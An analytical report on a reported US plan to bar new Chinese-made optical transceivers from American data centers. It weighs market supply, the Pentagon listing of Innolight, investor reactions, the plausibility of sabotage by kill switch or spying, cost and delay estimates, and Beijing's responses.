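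The Texas plant will help with the laser shortage but not much with assembly, because it makes the chips that go into modules, not the modules. Cignal AI notes that some of Coherent's module capacity is in China. If the ban covers modules made in China, or all foreign-made modules, new models from those plants could also need an exemption, so the ban could briefly reduce the output of the company best placed to benefit from it.

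Lumentum matters more as a laser supplier than as a module maker. It left the module business and returned only recently, by buying Cloud Light. It manufactures outside China, which makes it less exposed than Coherent. Its module business is also far smaller, with estimates ranging from 2% to 6% of the market.

Applied Optoelectronics, based in Sugar Land, Texas, had $81 million of data-center component revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cignal AI, while Innolight had $2.6 billion, or 32 times as much. A tenfold expansion would add about $730 million a quarter, or 28% of Innolight's sales. Applied Optoelectronics has long run a plant in Ningbo, China, as well as factories in Texas and Taiwan, so it too would have to consider where it makes new models.

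The three American companies have grown much more slowly than their Chinese rivals. Frost & Sullivan estimates that from 2023 to 2025, module revenue rose by an average of 186% a year at Eoptolink and 92% at Innolight, compared with 22% at Coherent, 19% at Applied Optoelectronics and 7% at Lumentum. A ban would presumably bring the American companies more orders, but they would have to start building well before the revenue arrived.

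Contract manufacturers may be a better hope. Nvidia and others rely heavily on Fabrinet to assemble their optics, and Sanmina and Jabil do similar work. Cignal AI reports that parts shortages had already kept Fabrinet's shipments below demand. It also doubts that these companies will invest heavily unless they trust Washington not to reverse the ban six months later.

Lumilens, an American startup founded in 2024, has also entered the market and has raised more than $700 million, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Lumilens Leaves Stealth Mode*. The company cites a McKinsey projection that production of 800G modules could fall 40% to 60% short of demand through 2027. Lumilens benefits from talk of a shortage, so the projection deserves some caution, but it fits what Fabrinet and the Chinese makers report. With supply this tight, American suppliers have little spare capacity.

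### What the Pentagon listing of Innolight does

On June 8, 2026, the Defense Department added Innolight to its list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after a section of a defense law. The list now has 188 entries, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026).

In October 2025, Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg wrote to the congressional defense committees to recommend adding eight companies to the list, including Innolight and Eoptolink. Semafor reports that the administration published an updated list in February 2026 and withdrew it minutes later. The House Select Committee on China named Innolight, but not Eoptolink, among the notable additions to the final version.

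Innolight denied the allegation in an announcement, saying that the Pentagon's finding and the grounds for it did not match the facts. The company said it was neither a Chinese military company nor part of China's program to merge military and civilian industry. It promised to present its evidence and take suitable measures to protect its interests.

The listing does not stop Amazon or Google from buying Innolight modules for their commercial data centers, and it does not automatically bring sanctions. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains that being listed at first mainly affected a company's reputation. Congress has since added restrictions, including a ban on Pentagon contracts with listed companies that took effect on June 30, 2026.

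As Congress enacted it in 2023, the ban on buying listed companies' goods through a third party starts only in June 2027 and has an exception for components. A transceiver inside a switch would probably qualify for that exception, which may be one reason why four senators want a separate law on transceivers. The Wire China writes that American companies can no longer use Innolight's components in any product for the military, but that seems too broad.

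A less obvious restriction, on lobbying, could matter more to the FCC's plan. Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that the Pentagon can no longer do business with a company that has hired a lobbyist who also works for a listed company. Any Washington firm that lobbied for Innolight against the ban would therefore risk losing its defense clients, so Innolight has to rely largely on its American customers to argue its case.

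Morrison Foerster warns that listed companies are also at greater risk of being added to a separate Treasury Department list of companies in which Americans may not invest.

### How investors reacted

The Pentagon listing did little lasting damage to Innolight's share price. The stock reached a record 1,416.88 yuan on June 22, two weeks after the listing, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong’s Largest Listing*. Shortly before Reuters reported the planned ban, the company raised $6.74 billion after costs by selling shares in Hong Kong, The Bamboo Works reports. That is about 135 times the Commerce Department's maximum offer to Coherent for its Texas plant.

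The Reuters report had a much bigger effect. On August 4, Lumentum shares rose 7%, Coherent 11% and Applied Optoelectronics 18%, according to Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026). Applied Optoelectronics, the smallest of the three, may have gained the most because even a few diverted orders would greatly increase its sales.

Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16% during trading the next day, and Eoptolink's fell too (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*). *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026) reports that the sell-off in Chinese optical stocks totaled $19.1 billion.

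The companies said little that day. Innolight noted only that the FCC had issued no document. Eoptolink said it could not verify the report, and the parts maker TFC said it was assessing the possible impact, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026).

By midday on October 30, Innolight's shares were at 573.57 yuan, down 47% from 1,072.50 yuan in late July, even though its profits had nearly tripled in a year. The threat of a ban was only one of several possible causes. On October 29, for example, the whole Chinese optics sector fell sharply, and TFC lost almost 20%.

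On the October 29 call, Innolight's managers tried to reassure investors about demand. They said that firm purchase orders already covered almost all of 2027, that no customer had canceled or cut its forecast, and that some large cloud companies had told them what they would need in 2028. Hyperscalers evidently did not expect to lose access to Innolight's current products soon. But the orders depend on the exemption for existing models, because a purchase order doesn't override an import ban.

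## The security argument for a ban

The US government has not published a security determination on transceivers. Reuters' sources described only a fear that Beijing could turn Chinese modules against US data centers. A ban on new models follows from that fear only if five premises hold:

- A manufacturer could build a transceiver that leaks data, carries malware or fails on command.
- The Chinese state could get a Chinese supplier to do this.
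- Buyers could not reliably detect the sabotage or contain it.
- Barring new models would reduce the risk.
- No narrower measure would do as well.

Nate Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, gave one of the most specific public accounts of the threat in RealClearDefense's *Electro-Industrial Stack Vulnerabilities* (2026). They wrote that makers could maliciously program the firmware in every module, adding kill switches that shut down data centers or code that gets into AI training systems. The House Select Committee on China bases its case more on who the supplier is. It wrote in a post quoted by AsiaOne that a company on the Pentagon's list "should not be wiring America's data centres".

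### Failing on command

A kill switch is the easiest of these to build. The microcontroller in every module already controls the laser, so firmware that turned the laser off would cut the link. The maker could set the trigger at the factory, so the module wouldn't have to analyze traffic or communicate with anyone in China. No one appears to have published a test of this on a data center module, but it would probably work.

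The damage would depend on how many modules failed together. Operators deal with single failures all the time. A mass failure is another matter, since one cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs nearly 18,500 transceivers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Take a data center with 3 million modules, 60% of them Chinese, and assume that a technician needs one minute to swap each:

3,000,000 × 0.60 × 1 minute = 30,000 hours of work

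Two hundred technicians working eight-hour days would need almost three weeks to install 1.8 million replacement transceivers, assuming that many were on hand. Resetting the firmware could be quicker, unless the sabotage had damaged the hardware.

The main objection is that Beijing could use a kill switch only once. Customers would trace the failures to the supplier within days, and Innolight, which earns most of its revenue outside China, would probably never sell to them again. That makes a kill switch useless for everyday pressure, but not in a war, when it would serve the same purpose as the Volt Typhoon hackers' access to American transport, energy and water systems. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at FDD, told a House subcommittee that the hackers had infiltrated those systems to lie dormant until a crisis.

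A saboteur could also make modules fail slowly. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst interviewed in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026), includes manipulated diagnostic information among the risks. A module that caused extra errors while reporting normal operation would waste expensive computing time, and its maker could blame the errors on a defect.

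### Infecting the host machine

To plant malware, a module would have to get harmful code into its host, the server or switch it plugs into. The obvious route is the management link, which follows an industry standard, OIF's *Common Management Interface Specification* (CMIS). This link is a two-wire connection separate from the fast data lanes. The host uses it to read and write entries in a fixed table in the module's memory. The module can alert the host, but it can't start a transfer.

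The module could still send a malformed answer, which might exploit a bug in the host software that reads it. Attacks of this kind are common enough elsewhere in computing that this one can't be ruled out. But the saboteur would need to know of a flaw in the particular software that Google or Microsoft runs, and that flaw would have to remain unfixed until the module arrived.

Irrational Analysis, in *Orange Man Attempted Chinese Transceiver Ban*, considers the whole idea absurd. The anonymous newsletter, whose author invests heavily in chip companies, singles out Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies as an expert who doesn't understand how transceivers work. It mostly insults Kaushik and doesn't set out his reasoning, but it raises good questions about how a module could read data that the host has already encrypted and how malware could pass through such a limited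 set of commands. It also notes that CMIS includes authentication based on signed keys.

The signed keys are the weakest part of the reply. A signature can show that a module or its firmware came from Innolight, but a module sabotaged by Innolight itself would also pass that test.

The FDD fellows' claim about AI training systems is harder to defend than their claim about kill switches. Besides using the management link, a module could try to alter the traffic itself, but it would have to recognize the right data among hundreds of billions of bits a second, change it, and recalculate the error checks so that the receiver didn't reject it. Encryption in the host would defeat this, because the receiver would discard any data altered on the way.

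### Stealing data

To spy, a module would have to read the traffic, pick out something useful and send it out of the data center. Cignal AI argues that transceivers can't do this because they have no external management connection and can't store or analyze the traffic that passes through them. It concludes that there is "no bona fide security risk".

Engineers have already built modules that do more than ordinary ones. *Ghost in the ethernet optic* (benjojo, 2022) describes a network engineer's trial of a "smart" module that a Russian company sold for about $150. It contained a small Linux computer with 512 megabytes of memory. The module could copy packets bound for chosen ports to that computer, and a more expensive software package could forward selected traffic to a remote destination.

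The module carried a gigabit a second, but its computer could handle only an eighth of that. It was also conspicuous, because it was much longer than a normal module and its case reached 55 to 60°C.

The closest peer-reviewed work is *FlexSFP* (Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues, 2025), which describes a transceiver with a programmable chip inside. The aim was to add useful functions, such as filtering, to old switches, not to study sabotage. The prototype rewrote the source addresses of packets at a full 10 gigabits a second and drew about 1.5 watts, compared with 0.9 for an ordinary module. The design also allows for reprogramming over the network.

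The chip handled 64 bits at a time:

64 bits × 156.25 million steps per second = 10 billion bits per second

An 800G module carries 80 times as much. At the same clock speed, the chip would have to handle 5,120 bits at once. Tulumello and colleagues write that size, power and heat become constraints even at 100 gigabits, and that deep inspection of traffic is beyond the design. But their chip used an old manufacturing process, and faster modules have more room and a larger power budget. A state that could afford a custom chip might build something much more capable than an academic prototype. It would also have to either hide an extra chip from customers who test modules for months or subvert the signal processor, which in the fastest Chinese modules comes from Broadcom or Marvell.

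Getting the data out may be harder than reading it. A training cluster's network can be completely private, so a packet sent to an outside address would not arrive. The management link is too slow for bulk theft. At a megabit a second, which is fast for this type of link, a module would need more than nine days to send one second of 800G traffic, and the host would have to cooperate. The link could still carry a small secret such as a password.

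Stolen data could also leave by radio. In *Reflecthernet* (2026), researchers put an implant in a copper network cable and recovered nearly all of the cable's traffic from three meters away by bouncing radio waves off the implant. The link ran at 100 megabits per second, while an 800G module is 8,000 times faster, and the attacker needs antennas close by. A spy who could get that close in a guarded data center would probably have better ways to steal data.

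### Whether anyone has found a sabotaged transceiver

No confirmed data-access incident involving a Chinese transceiver supplier has become public, according to Fusion Worldwide, a distributor of electronic components. The consultants in Schuman's article agreed that the concern was valid but still hypothetical.

The nearest claim involves a different part, the Ethernet connector. In 2018, Yossi Appleboum of the security company Sepio Systems said he had found a tiny computer inside a modified connector on a Supermicro server. DV Hardware reports that Supermicro said it knew of no unauthorized components. Bloomberg had published a related claim about spy chips on Supermicro's circuit boards. A year later, Sophos News (2019) wrote that no evidence had emerged to support Bloomberg's claim, and that attackers had many easier ways to get into equipment.

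The lack of a known case is stronger evidence against data theft than against a kill switch. Network operators would have had many chances to notice modules sending data out for years, while an unused kill switch would leave no incident to report. US agencies may have classified evidence, but they have presented none publicly.

### Could Beijing get a supplier to do it?

The Chinese government could probably force a Chinese transceiver maker to cooperate if it wanted to badly enough. Nikakhtar (2024), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, said that Chinese law requires companies to hand over sensitive data whenever the Communist Party asks, and that the party routinely installs officials inside private firms. No Chinese transceiver maker could count on a court to protect it if it refused an order from the security services.

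However, a law about data transfers gives Beijing little, because Innolight doesn't hold its customers' traffic. To sabotage a product instead, the state would have to get the company to risk its entire export business or recruit an engineer who could change the firmware without the managers knowing.

A planted engineer is a realistic threat, but not only at Chinese companies. Coherent makes some of its modules in China, and its staff there are subject to the same laws. A spy agency can also tamper with equipment after it leaves the factory. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019), a study of hardware sabotage, cites the allegation that the US National Security Agency intercepted communications equipment in transit and installed backdoors, including altered firmware in Cisco routers. If that is true, the maker's nationality offered no protection. But Chinese ownership does make sabotage easier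 to arrange and to repeat across millions of units, which matters most for a kill switch.

### Could buyers catch it or contain it?

Transceivers are easier to isolate than most of the connected products that worry Washington. FDD (2026) warns that makers of cellular modules, which connect machines to phone networks, keep remote access so they can update the software over the air. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) joined other House leaders in urging the Commerce Department to act because entities abroad can control or update connected products. Their list of urgent sectors included AI data center equipment but didn't mention transceivers.

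A transceiver has no such remote channel. According to an OIF (2024) seminar, the host passes new firmware into the module through the management interface. The operator therefore decides when to install an update, but usually can't tell what the update contains, and the original firmware comes from the factory.

Encryption is the best defense against data theft, provided the switch or server encrypts the traffic before it reaches the module. The module then receives only scrambled bits, though it can still measure how much traffic passes and when. Cignal AI says that hyperscalers in many cases specify MACsec, a standard that encrypts traffic on each link. Irrational Analysis says that hosts encrypt all data, which is probably an exaggeration.

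Some designs encrypt inside the module instead. The OIF, the standards body behind CMIS, has a project on MACsec for 1.6T modules in hyperscaler networks, with the encryption done in the module's signal processor. This protects against someone who taps the fiber between two buildings, but not against the module itself, which receives the data before encrypting it. A buyer can therefore specify MACsec, as Cignal AI describes, and still have no protection from a dishonest module maker.

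Firmware checks are less developed. According to SNIA (2025), a storage industry association, the SPDM standard lets a machine confirm a device's identity and the integrity of its firmware. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists network chips that support SPDM, but no optical modules. Even if optical modules fully supported it, the check would only show that their firmware matched the version the maker had declared. It would detect firmware that someone had swapped in a warehouse, but not a kill switch that the maker had put in the official version.

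Physical inspection can reveal altered hardware. But *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey about brain implants and similar devices, considers imaging circuits impractical at the scale of mass deployment. Buyers can inspect a sample. If a saboteur altered one module in a thousand, a buyer would have to examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including a bad one:

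1 − 0.999^3,000 = 0.95

A mass shutdown requires sabotage in a large share of the modules, so almost any sample would include a sabotaged one. The sabotage would be hard to recognize, because dormant code does nothing in an ordinary test and a reviewer without the source code could easily miss a few lines among thousands.

An operator can limit a mass failure without inspecting any modules by splitting its parallel links between Chinese and non-Chinese suppliers. A kill switch in the Chinese modules would then slow the cluster but not disconnect it. Buying from both Innolight and Eoptolink wouldn't help, since the Chinese government could give orders to both. Non-Chinese makers currently have little spare capacity, so many operators couldn't split their links this way at full scale.

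### What a ban on new models would change

A ban would not immediately change the risk from Chinese transceivers, because it would apply to new models and leave installed modules and already authorized models alone. It would not remove any kill switches Beijing may have already put in 800G modules. Beijing could also still try to add them through a firmware update to modules that American companies are allowed to keep.

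FDD (2026) made much the same complaint about other equipment, objecting that older Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision gear remains eligible for use. In August 2026 comments to the FCC, the foundation asked the agency to screen even minor security updates from listed companies and sectors. Screening transceiver updates in this way could close off updates as a route of attack, but it would also delay fixes for unintentional flaws.

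The risk would fall as operators replaced old modules. Suppose a data center starts with 60% Chinese modules and each year replaces a fifth of all its modules with new non-Chinese ones. After three years the Chinese share would be:

60% × 0.8³ = 31%

Halving the number of Chinese modules would make a mass failure much less damaging, because technicians would have half as many to replace. It would do less to prevent espionage, since one well-placed module might be enough. The number of Chinese modules would fall more slowly if an operator bought old Chinese models for repairs.

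Under a ban, hackers would also still have their usual ways in. Montgomery calls the FCC's bans vital but concedes that the Salt Typhoon hackers entered American phone networks through flaws in Cisco routers. Aman Mahapatra, a consultant whom Schuman interviewed, called the near-term spying risk from current Chinese optics "thin". Mahapatra said security chiefs would be responding to headlines if they moved money to that risk from protecting against compromised software suppliers and stolen logins. This argument is convincing on espionage, but it doesn't address the risk of a coordinated shutdown.

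### Narrower measures

The argument's least convincing premise is that no narrower measure would work as well as a ban. Flavio Villanustre, the security chief at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told Schuman that testing and quality controls would be far more reasonable than a blanket ban. Testing alone probably wouldn't find dormant code, but the government could combine it with stronger conditions.

FDD's August comments list those conditions well, though the foundation wants them alongside bans and wasn't writing about transceivers. Under its proposal, an American firm using a foreign design would need exclusive control over compiling, signing and delivering the firmware. It would also have to block outside update routes and get independent security evaluations. Otherwise, its product would count as a listed company's. A hyperscaler could demand the same from Innolight. If the hyperscaler built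 the firmware itself from source code its engineers had read, a hidden kill switch would have to be in the hardware, where it is harder to add and harder to change later.

The table compares the options for modules from a supplier that the buyer doesn't trust.

| Measure | Data theft | Malware | Shutdown on command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in the host | Hides the contents of traffic | Stops altered traffic but not attacks through the management link | No protection |
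| Firmware built by the buyer | Helps unless the hardware is altered too | Same | Same |
| Inspecting samples | Can find extra chips, may miss rare ones | May miss dormant code | May miss dormant code |
| Several suppliers from different countries | Little protection | Little protection | Limits how much fails at once |
| Ban on new Chinese models | Protects new modules only | Protects new modules only | Protects new modules only, so benefits grow slowly |

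Encryption in the host protects against data theft better than a ban would, because it works on installed modules as well as new ones and also protects against tampered American modules. A ban has an advantage in preventing a shutdown, because the buyer no longer has to prove that thousands of lines of code are harmless. Limiting the Chinese share of each cluster might provide much of that benefit at a lower cost, but regulators would have to inspect private networks to enforce the limit, and the FCC's authorization system has no obvious way to do that.

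### Dependence on a rival's supply

Dependence on China can be dangerous even if nobody tampers with a module. According to a commentary the Foundation for American Innovation published in May, the problem is that energy providers, cloud services, telecom networks and AI clusters rely on parts that come mostly from Chinese firms. Beijing could gain leverage by threatening to stop selling them.

The argument that China could cut off exports requires much less speculation than the argument about sabotage. Chinese suppliers' market shares are well documented, and governments restrict exports fairly often. But a cutoff would do less harm, because installed modules would keep running and only expansion and repairs would stop, while a kill switch could take down a working data center overnight.

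A ban would itself cut off some of the supply that Washington fears losing. Supporters can reply that a planned reduction is better than a sudden one, and that American makers won't build factories while cheaper Chinese modules are available. Cignal AI notes that the administration took the opposite approach in 2025, when it excluded transceivers from its new tariffs.

The reported terms of the ban fit the dependence argument better than the sabotage argument. If officials believed that Chinese modules contained kill switches, it would be strange to exempt the models already shipping in volume, and even stranger to wait for 3.2-terabit modules. Both choices make sense if the aim is to give other suppliers time to expand. But subsidies or purchase commitments could also help those suppliers expand, and neither would require the government to find that a Japanese or Chinese module was a security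 threat.

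## The argument that a ban would slow data-center construction

On August 13, nine days after the first Reuters report, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group for technology companies, wrote to the FCC asking it to "refrain from adding optical transceivers" to its blacklist. ITI warned that supply disruptions could affect data center construction and American leadership in AI.

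Several companies also lobbied in private, meeting staff of the National Security Council and the White House's science and technology office within weeks of the August report. Reuters named only Microsoft in a story that AsiaOne carried on November 11. A week later, in another story reprinted by AsiaOne, Reuters added Amazon, Google, Meta, Cisco and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. Lobbying the National Security Council made sense because one of its committees could make the security finding that the FCC needs for a listing.

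The companies argue that a ban would cause a shortage of transceivers. They say a big AI data center needs hundreds of thousands or even millions of them, Chinese firms make about two-thirds of the world's supply, and other makers can't expand fast enough to fill the gap. As a result, they argue, AI chips would sit idle for lack of modules to connect them, new sites would open late, and the United States would lose some of its lead over China.

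John Miller, ITI's general counsel, told Reuters that a ban could arguably grind the rollout "to a halt", which is much stronger than the wording Reuters quoted from ITI's letter. One of two networking equipment vendors who spoke anonymously to Fierce Network said that "virtually nothing" would get built in the United States. These predictions might be about right for a sudden ban on every Chinese module, but the reported draft is much narrower.

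### How many modules a site would have to replace

The following example is only an illustration. Suppose a site needs one million modules, and Chinese firms would otherwise supply two-thirds of every type:

1,000,000 × 2/3 = 667,000 Chinese modules

How many of these the owner has to replace depends on the ban's scope and when the site opens. At a hypothetical site equipped in 2027, 30% of the modules are models introduced after the ban, and none can carry 3.2 terabits. At a hypothetical site equipped in 2029, 70% are models introduced after the ban, including the 40% that can carry 3.2 terabits.

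| What the ban covers | Modules to replace, 2027 site | Modules to replace, 2029 site |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese modules | 667,000 | 667,000 |
| New Chinese models only | 200,000 | 467,000 |
| Chinese 3.2-terabit modules only | 0 | 267,000 |

On these assumptions, the reported ban would affect fewer than a third of the Chinese modules in 2027. Miller warned about idle chips that cloud companies had already bought, but most of those chips need today's modules, which would stay on sale. The argument is stronger for data centers built later. Microsoft had 35 US data centers under construction and another 134 planned, according to Reuters, which cited figures from the market intelligence company Cleanview. A ban on new models would mainly affect the planned ones.

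The 30% assumption could easily be too low. Cignal AI thinks revised and cheaper versions of 800G and 1.6T modules would certainly count as new. It expects many revisions to 1.6T modules, which are still at an early stage, and another round of cost reductions for 800G modules. If 60% of the modules for the 2027 site were new models, the owner would have to replace 400,000 instead of 200,000. Old models would remain legal, but buyers would miss out on the savings from later versions.

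An owner could also replace a banned module with an older Chinese one. Two 1.6T modules can carry as much data as one 3.2T module, but they need more switch ports, more fiber and probably more power. This would be a poor way to build a new cluster, but it would be better than leaving the cluster unconnected.

FCC rules apply only to the US market, so a hyperscaler could also send its non-Chinese modules to American sites and put new Chinese models in its data centers abroad. The supply of non-Chinese modules would still fall well short of North America's needs. Frost & Sullivan's 2025 figures imply that companies other than the eight largest Chinese makers sold 43% of the world's modules by value, while North America bought about 38%. But the 43% includes modules for telecom networks and slower links, and Chinese makers are strongest in the fast modules that AI clusters need.

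The shortage would mostly affect links inside buildings. Cignal AI expects little effect on the more complex modules that carry data over long distances, because non-Chinese companies such as Ciena, Nokia and Cisco's subsidiary Acacia dominate that market and make their modules outside China.

### How long replacement would take

The executives told the White House that American companies could need up to a decade to comply, according to two people familiar with the matter. That makes more sense if "comply" meant doing without Chinese suppliers altogether, because a listing requires nothing of a company that keeps buying old models.

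Vendors who spoke to Fierce Network estimated that a rushed factory would take two to three years to build, and that moving the entire supply chain to the United States could take five to ten. Parts suppliers are concentrated around plants in Malaysia and China, and much of the skilled workforce is in Southeast Asia.

A ban on Chinese modules alone wouldn't require suppliers to move production to the United States, because buyers could turn to other companies' plants in Malaysia or Thailand. The longer estimate would be more relevant if the FCC listed all foreign modules and granted approvals only to suppliers that promised to make that move.

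A China-only ban seems more likely to cause a serious shortage lasting two or three years than one lasting ten. This is consistent with Counterpoint Research's doubts about the first 12 to 24 months. In a note published by I-Connect007, TrendForce estimates that Chinese makers serving North America will have about 46% of the world's manufacturing capacity in 2026. Customers would also have to test and approve modules from any new plant before relying on them.

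If the FCC published the ban at the end of 2026 and companies started work on new factories immediately, the first factories would open between late 2028 and late 2029. Data centers are due to install 3.2-terabit modules widely in 2029, so a ban limited to those modules would take effect at about the time the factories were ready. A ban on all new models would start to cause shortages a year or two earlier.

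Exemptions could help, but if the FCC's router approvals are a guide, they would mostly cover modules from non-Chinese companies. If a shortage developed, the government could exempt a whole class of Chinese modules, and the FCC has narrowed a listing within weeks before, for power inverters. But a hyperscaler plans its network long before the modules arrive, and it can't plan around an exemption that officials might grant later.

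### Whether a ban would bring new factories

Supporters of a ban can reply that American capacity is small because Chinese modules are cheap, and that shutting out new Chinese models would give investors a reason to expand it. There is some evidence that guaranteed demand encourages domestic production. IEEE ComSoc's *AOI’s Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes* describes a contract for Applied Optoelectronics, the small Texas company, to supply an unnamed customer with 800G modules and laser diodes from December 2026 through December 2030. The customer committed to spending at least about $1.5 billion, and the deal includes domestic manufacturing requirements.

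Spread over 16 quarters, the minimum comes to about $94 million a quarter. That is more than the company's data-center revenue in early 2026, but under 4% of Innolight's. Electronics360 suggested that the administration may have been planning ahead for a ban when the Commerce Department offered Coherent money for its Texas plant. The most Coherent can get from that offer is one-thirtieth of the total minimum.

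The Applied Optoelectronics deal dates from June, before anyone had reported a ban, so it also shows that shortages alone can lead a buyer to pay for American production. Cloud builders were also expanding from the usual two or three suppliers to between five and seven, according to findings by the research firm LightCounting cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* (2026). A ban would speed up this diversification, but supporters can't credit it with factories that companies would have built anyway.

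A ban also gives investors less assurance than a contract, because the government can withdraw a listing at any time, while a customer with a minimum commitment has to pay. The biggest American suppliers may not want to make modules, either. Cignal AI says that Lumentum, Broadcom and Coherent already sell the components with the highest margins and don't want to be in the module business.

Price is another obstacle. One of the vendors told Fierce Network that customers expect to pay 5% to 7% more for American-made equipment, while manufacturers expect the premium to be closer to 25%. Unless someone covers the difference, a new factory could lose its customers as soon as the shortage ends.

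The other vendor preferred the model of the government's $42.5 billion broadband program, BEAD, which requires recipients to buy certain network equipment made in the United States. The vendor said it succeeded because Commerce officials first asked manufacturers what they could feasibly make, and manufacturers knew that customers would pay more. But the department's telecom agency has let federally funded broadband projects use foreign optical modules, so the program may have worked partly because it didn't require American transceivers.

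### Idle chips and more expensive modules

The companies lobbying against the ban benefit from cheap modules, which is a good reason to distrust their more dramatic forecasts. But they are probably more worried about shortages than about the price of modules. Counterpoint warns that a missing batch of transceivers can leave billions of dollars' worth of AI chips idle, and that restrictions could delay new clusters by "multiple quarters".

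A made-up example shows why delay matters more than price. Say that an AI chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 and last five years, and that the chip needs six modules at $600 each. A 25% premium on the modules would add:

6 × $600 × 0.25 = $900

If the modules arrive six months late, the chip loses a tenth of its useful life:

$40,000 × 0.10 = $4,000

With these numbers, the delay costs more than four times as much as the premium, so the owner would rather pay double for modules than wait six months for them.

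A vendor told Fierce Network that broadband and wireless companies, which compete with hyperscalers for transceivers, could be left without supply, as buyers with less purchasing power already were in the memory chip shortage. Jimmy Yu of the research firm Dell'Oro expected any disruption to raise prices sharply across the industry, according to Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be ‘terrible,’ analysts say*.

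Late transceivers delay a data center only if they arrive after everything else it needs, such as electricity and memory chips. Reuters' sources said the companies had warned of "further slowing" the rollout, which suggests it was already behind. None of the public forecasts separates the delay a ban would cause from delays that would happen anyway, so Counterpoint's "multiple quarters" is best read as an estimate for clusters that lack only transceivers.

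### The estimates from CCIA

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what a transceiver ban would cost. The closest estimates are from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group, which puts the cost of the FCC's entire 2026 Covered List regime at $5.3 billion over five years, or $7.7 billion with proposed rules included. That regime doesn't yet cover transceivers.

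CCIA (2026) compares its total with the FCC's estimate of $489 million and concludes that the FCC's figure greatly understates the cost. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the FCC estimated only the cost of the rules it adopted on July 22 and published its estimate before it listed inverters and robots.

CCIA's *The Supply Chain Costs of the FCC's 2026 Covered List Regime* attributes about $4.4 billion in costs to the rules that allow only domestic production. It estimates that barring only production in adversary countries instead would save $4.3 billion. If that is right, nearly all of this cost comes from shutting out goods made in friendly countries rather than Chinese ones.

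Transceivers are different because the Chinese companies are the main suppliers, so even a ban that spared Japan and Malaysia would remove much of what American buyers want. CCIA (2026) asked the FCC in September to adopt "a more targeted approach focused on foreign adversaries", and a ban on new models from Innolight and Eoptolink would arguably fit that description. The group's general advice therefore gives its members little basis for opposing a China-only transceiver ban.

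A rough calculation suggests how large the direct cost could be. Frost & Sullivan put the North American module market at 61.8 billion yuan in 2025, or about $9.3 billion. If Chinese makers supplied 60% of that and buyers paid 25% more for replacements:

$9.3 billion × 0.60 × 0.25 = $1.4 billion a year

That is more than the annual average of CCIA's $5.3 billion figure. The higher estimate assumes that buyers replace every Chinese module, which the reported draft wouldn't require for years. On the other hand, it uses 2025 volumes, although the market has grown very quickly since then, and it leaves out the cost of delays.

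### Whether China would gain

Microsoft and the other companies told officials that a ban could irreparably damage the American lead in AI, according to Reuters' sources. "Irreparably" is hard to justify, because new factories would eventually end the shortage. But even a temporary delay could matter a lot if the next few years of AI development are unusually important. One of the vendors quoted by Fierce Network said a slowdown would be "a disaster for us".

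China wouldn't necessarily speed up, though. Chinese cloud companies could buy the modules that Americans no longer wanted, perhaps at a discount, but they already have the world's largest transceiver makers at home. Their shortage is of advanced AI chips, because of US export controls. The ban would therefore shrink the American lead by however long it delayed American clusters, without speeding up China much.

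Supporters of a ban could also use the industry's warnings as evidence for their side. The more credible the warnings are, the more they support the Foundation for American Innovation's point about Chinese leverage and the case for finding other suppliers. But they also make it more important not to cut off Chinese suppliers too soon.

### Why the plan was still advancing in November

Officials had reasons to listen to the companies. President Trump has been more conciliatory toward China in his second term, as Beijing controls exports of the rare-earth minerals that manufacturers need. Trump hosted President Xi at a White House state dinner on September 24. The executives also warned that China could retaliate by blocking exports of indium phosphide.

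The FCC has departed from the softer line, making four category listings in under a year. China hawks in Washington, including the House Select Committee on China, want it to go ahead with the transceiver ban too.

The White House also sees the earlier bans as good for the economy. An official credited them with billions of dollars in manufacturing investment and thousands of American jobs, but gave Reuters no breakdown. Companies presumably made some of that investment to get conditional approvals, which require a plan for producing in the United States. Even so, if the administration believes these numbers, it is less likely to accept the industry's forecast that a transceiver ban would only do economic harm.

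Reuters partly attributed the plan's momentum to the revelations about Nvidia's chief executive, which also drew attention to smuggled AI chips.

The lobbying may still have had some effect, since the 3.2-terabit option that officials were considering would address most of the industry's complaints about 2027 and 2028. When Reuters reported in mid-November that the measure was moving forward, it didn't say which version. Coherent's shares rose 2.2% and Lumentum's 1.5%, much smaller gains than the 11% and 7% in August. Investors may have expected the news or doubted that the final ban would bring the two companies many orders soon.

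## China's response and its means of retaliation

Chinese officials have objected to the transceiver plan and threatened to respond if it harms China. No countermeasure aimed at the plan was publicly known by early December 2026.

### What officials said about transceivers

The known official comments on the plan came from the Chinese embassy in Washington. In August the embassy urged the US government to listen to businesses on both sides and to stop "smearing Chinese companies", Tom's Hardware reported. It also threatened that China would take "all necessary measures" in response to any action that seriously harmed its interests, according to Guancha's Chinese account.

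The phrase doesn't commit Beijing to any specific response. The embassy didn't say what China would do, when, or how much harm would count as serious. Beijing could also decide for itself that a formal protest was all that was necessary.

The embassy's later statements were no stronger, even though the plan was advancing. According to AsiaOne, on November 11 the embassy accused Washington of "abusing state power to unjustifiably suppress Chinese companies" and promised to safeguard their rights, but didn't mention a response. A week later it told Reuters, in the story AsiaOne reprinted, that China would "continue to do what is necessary" to defend its companies, and the word "continue" doesn't suggest a new policy.

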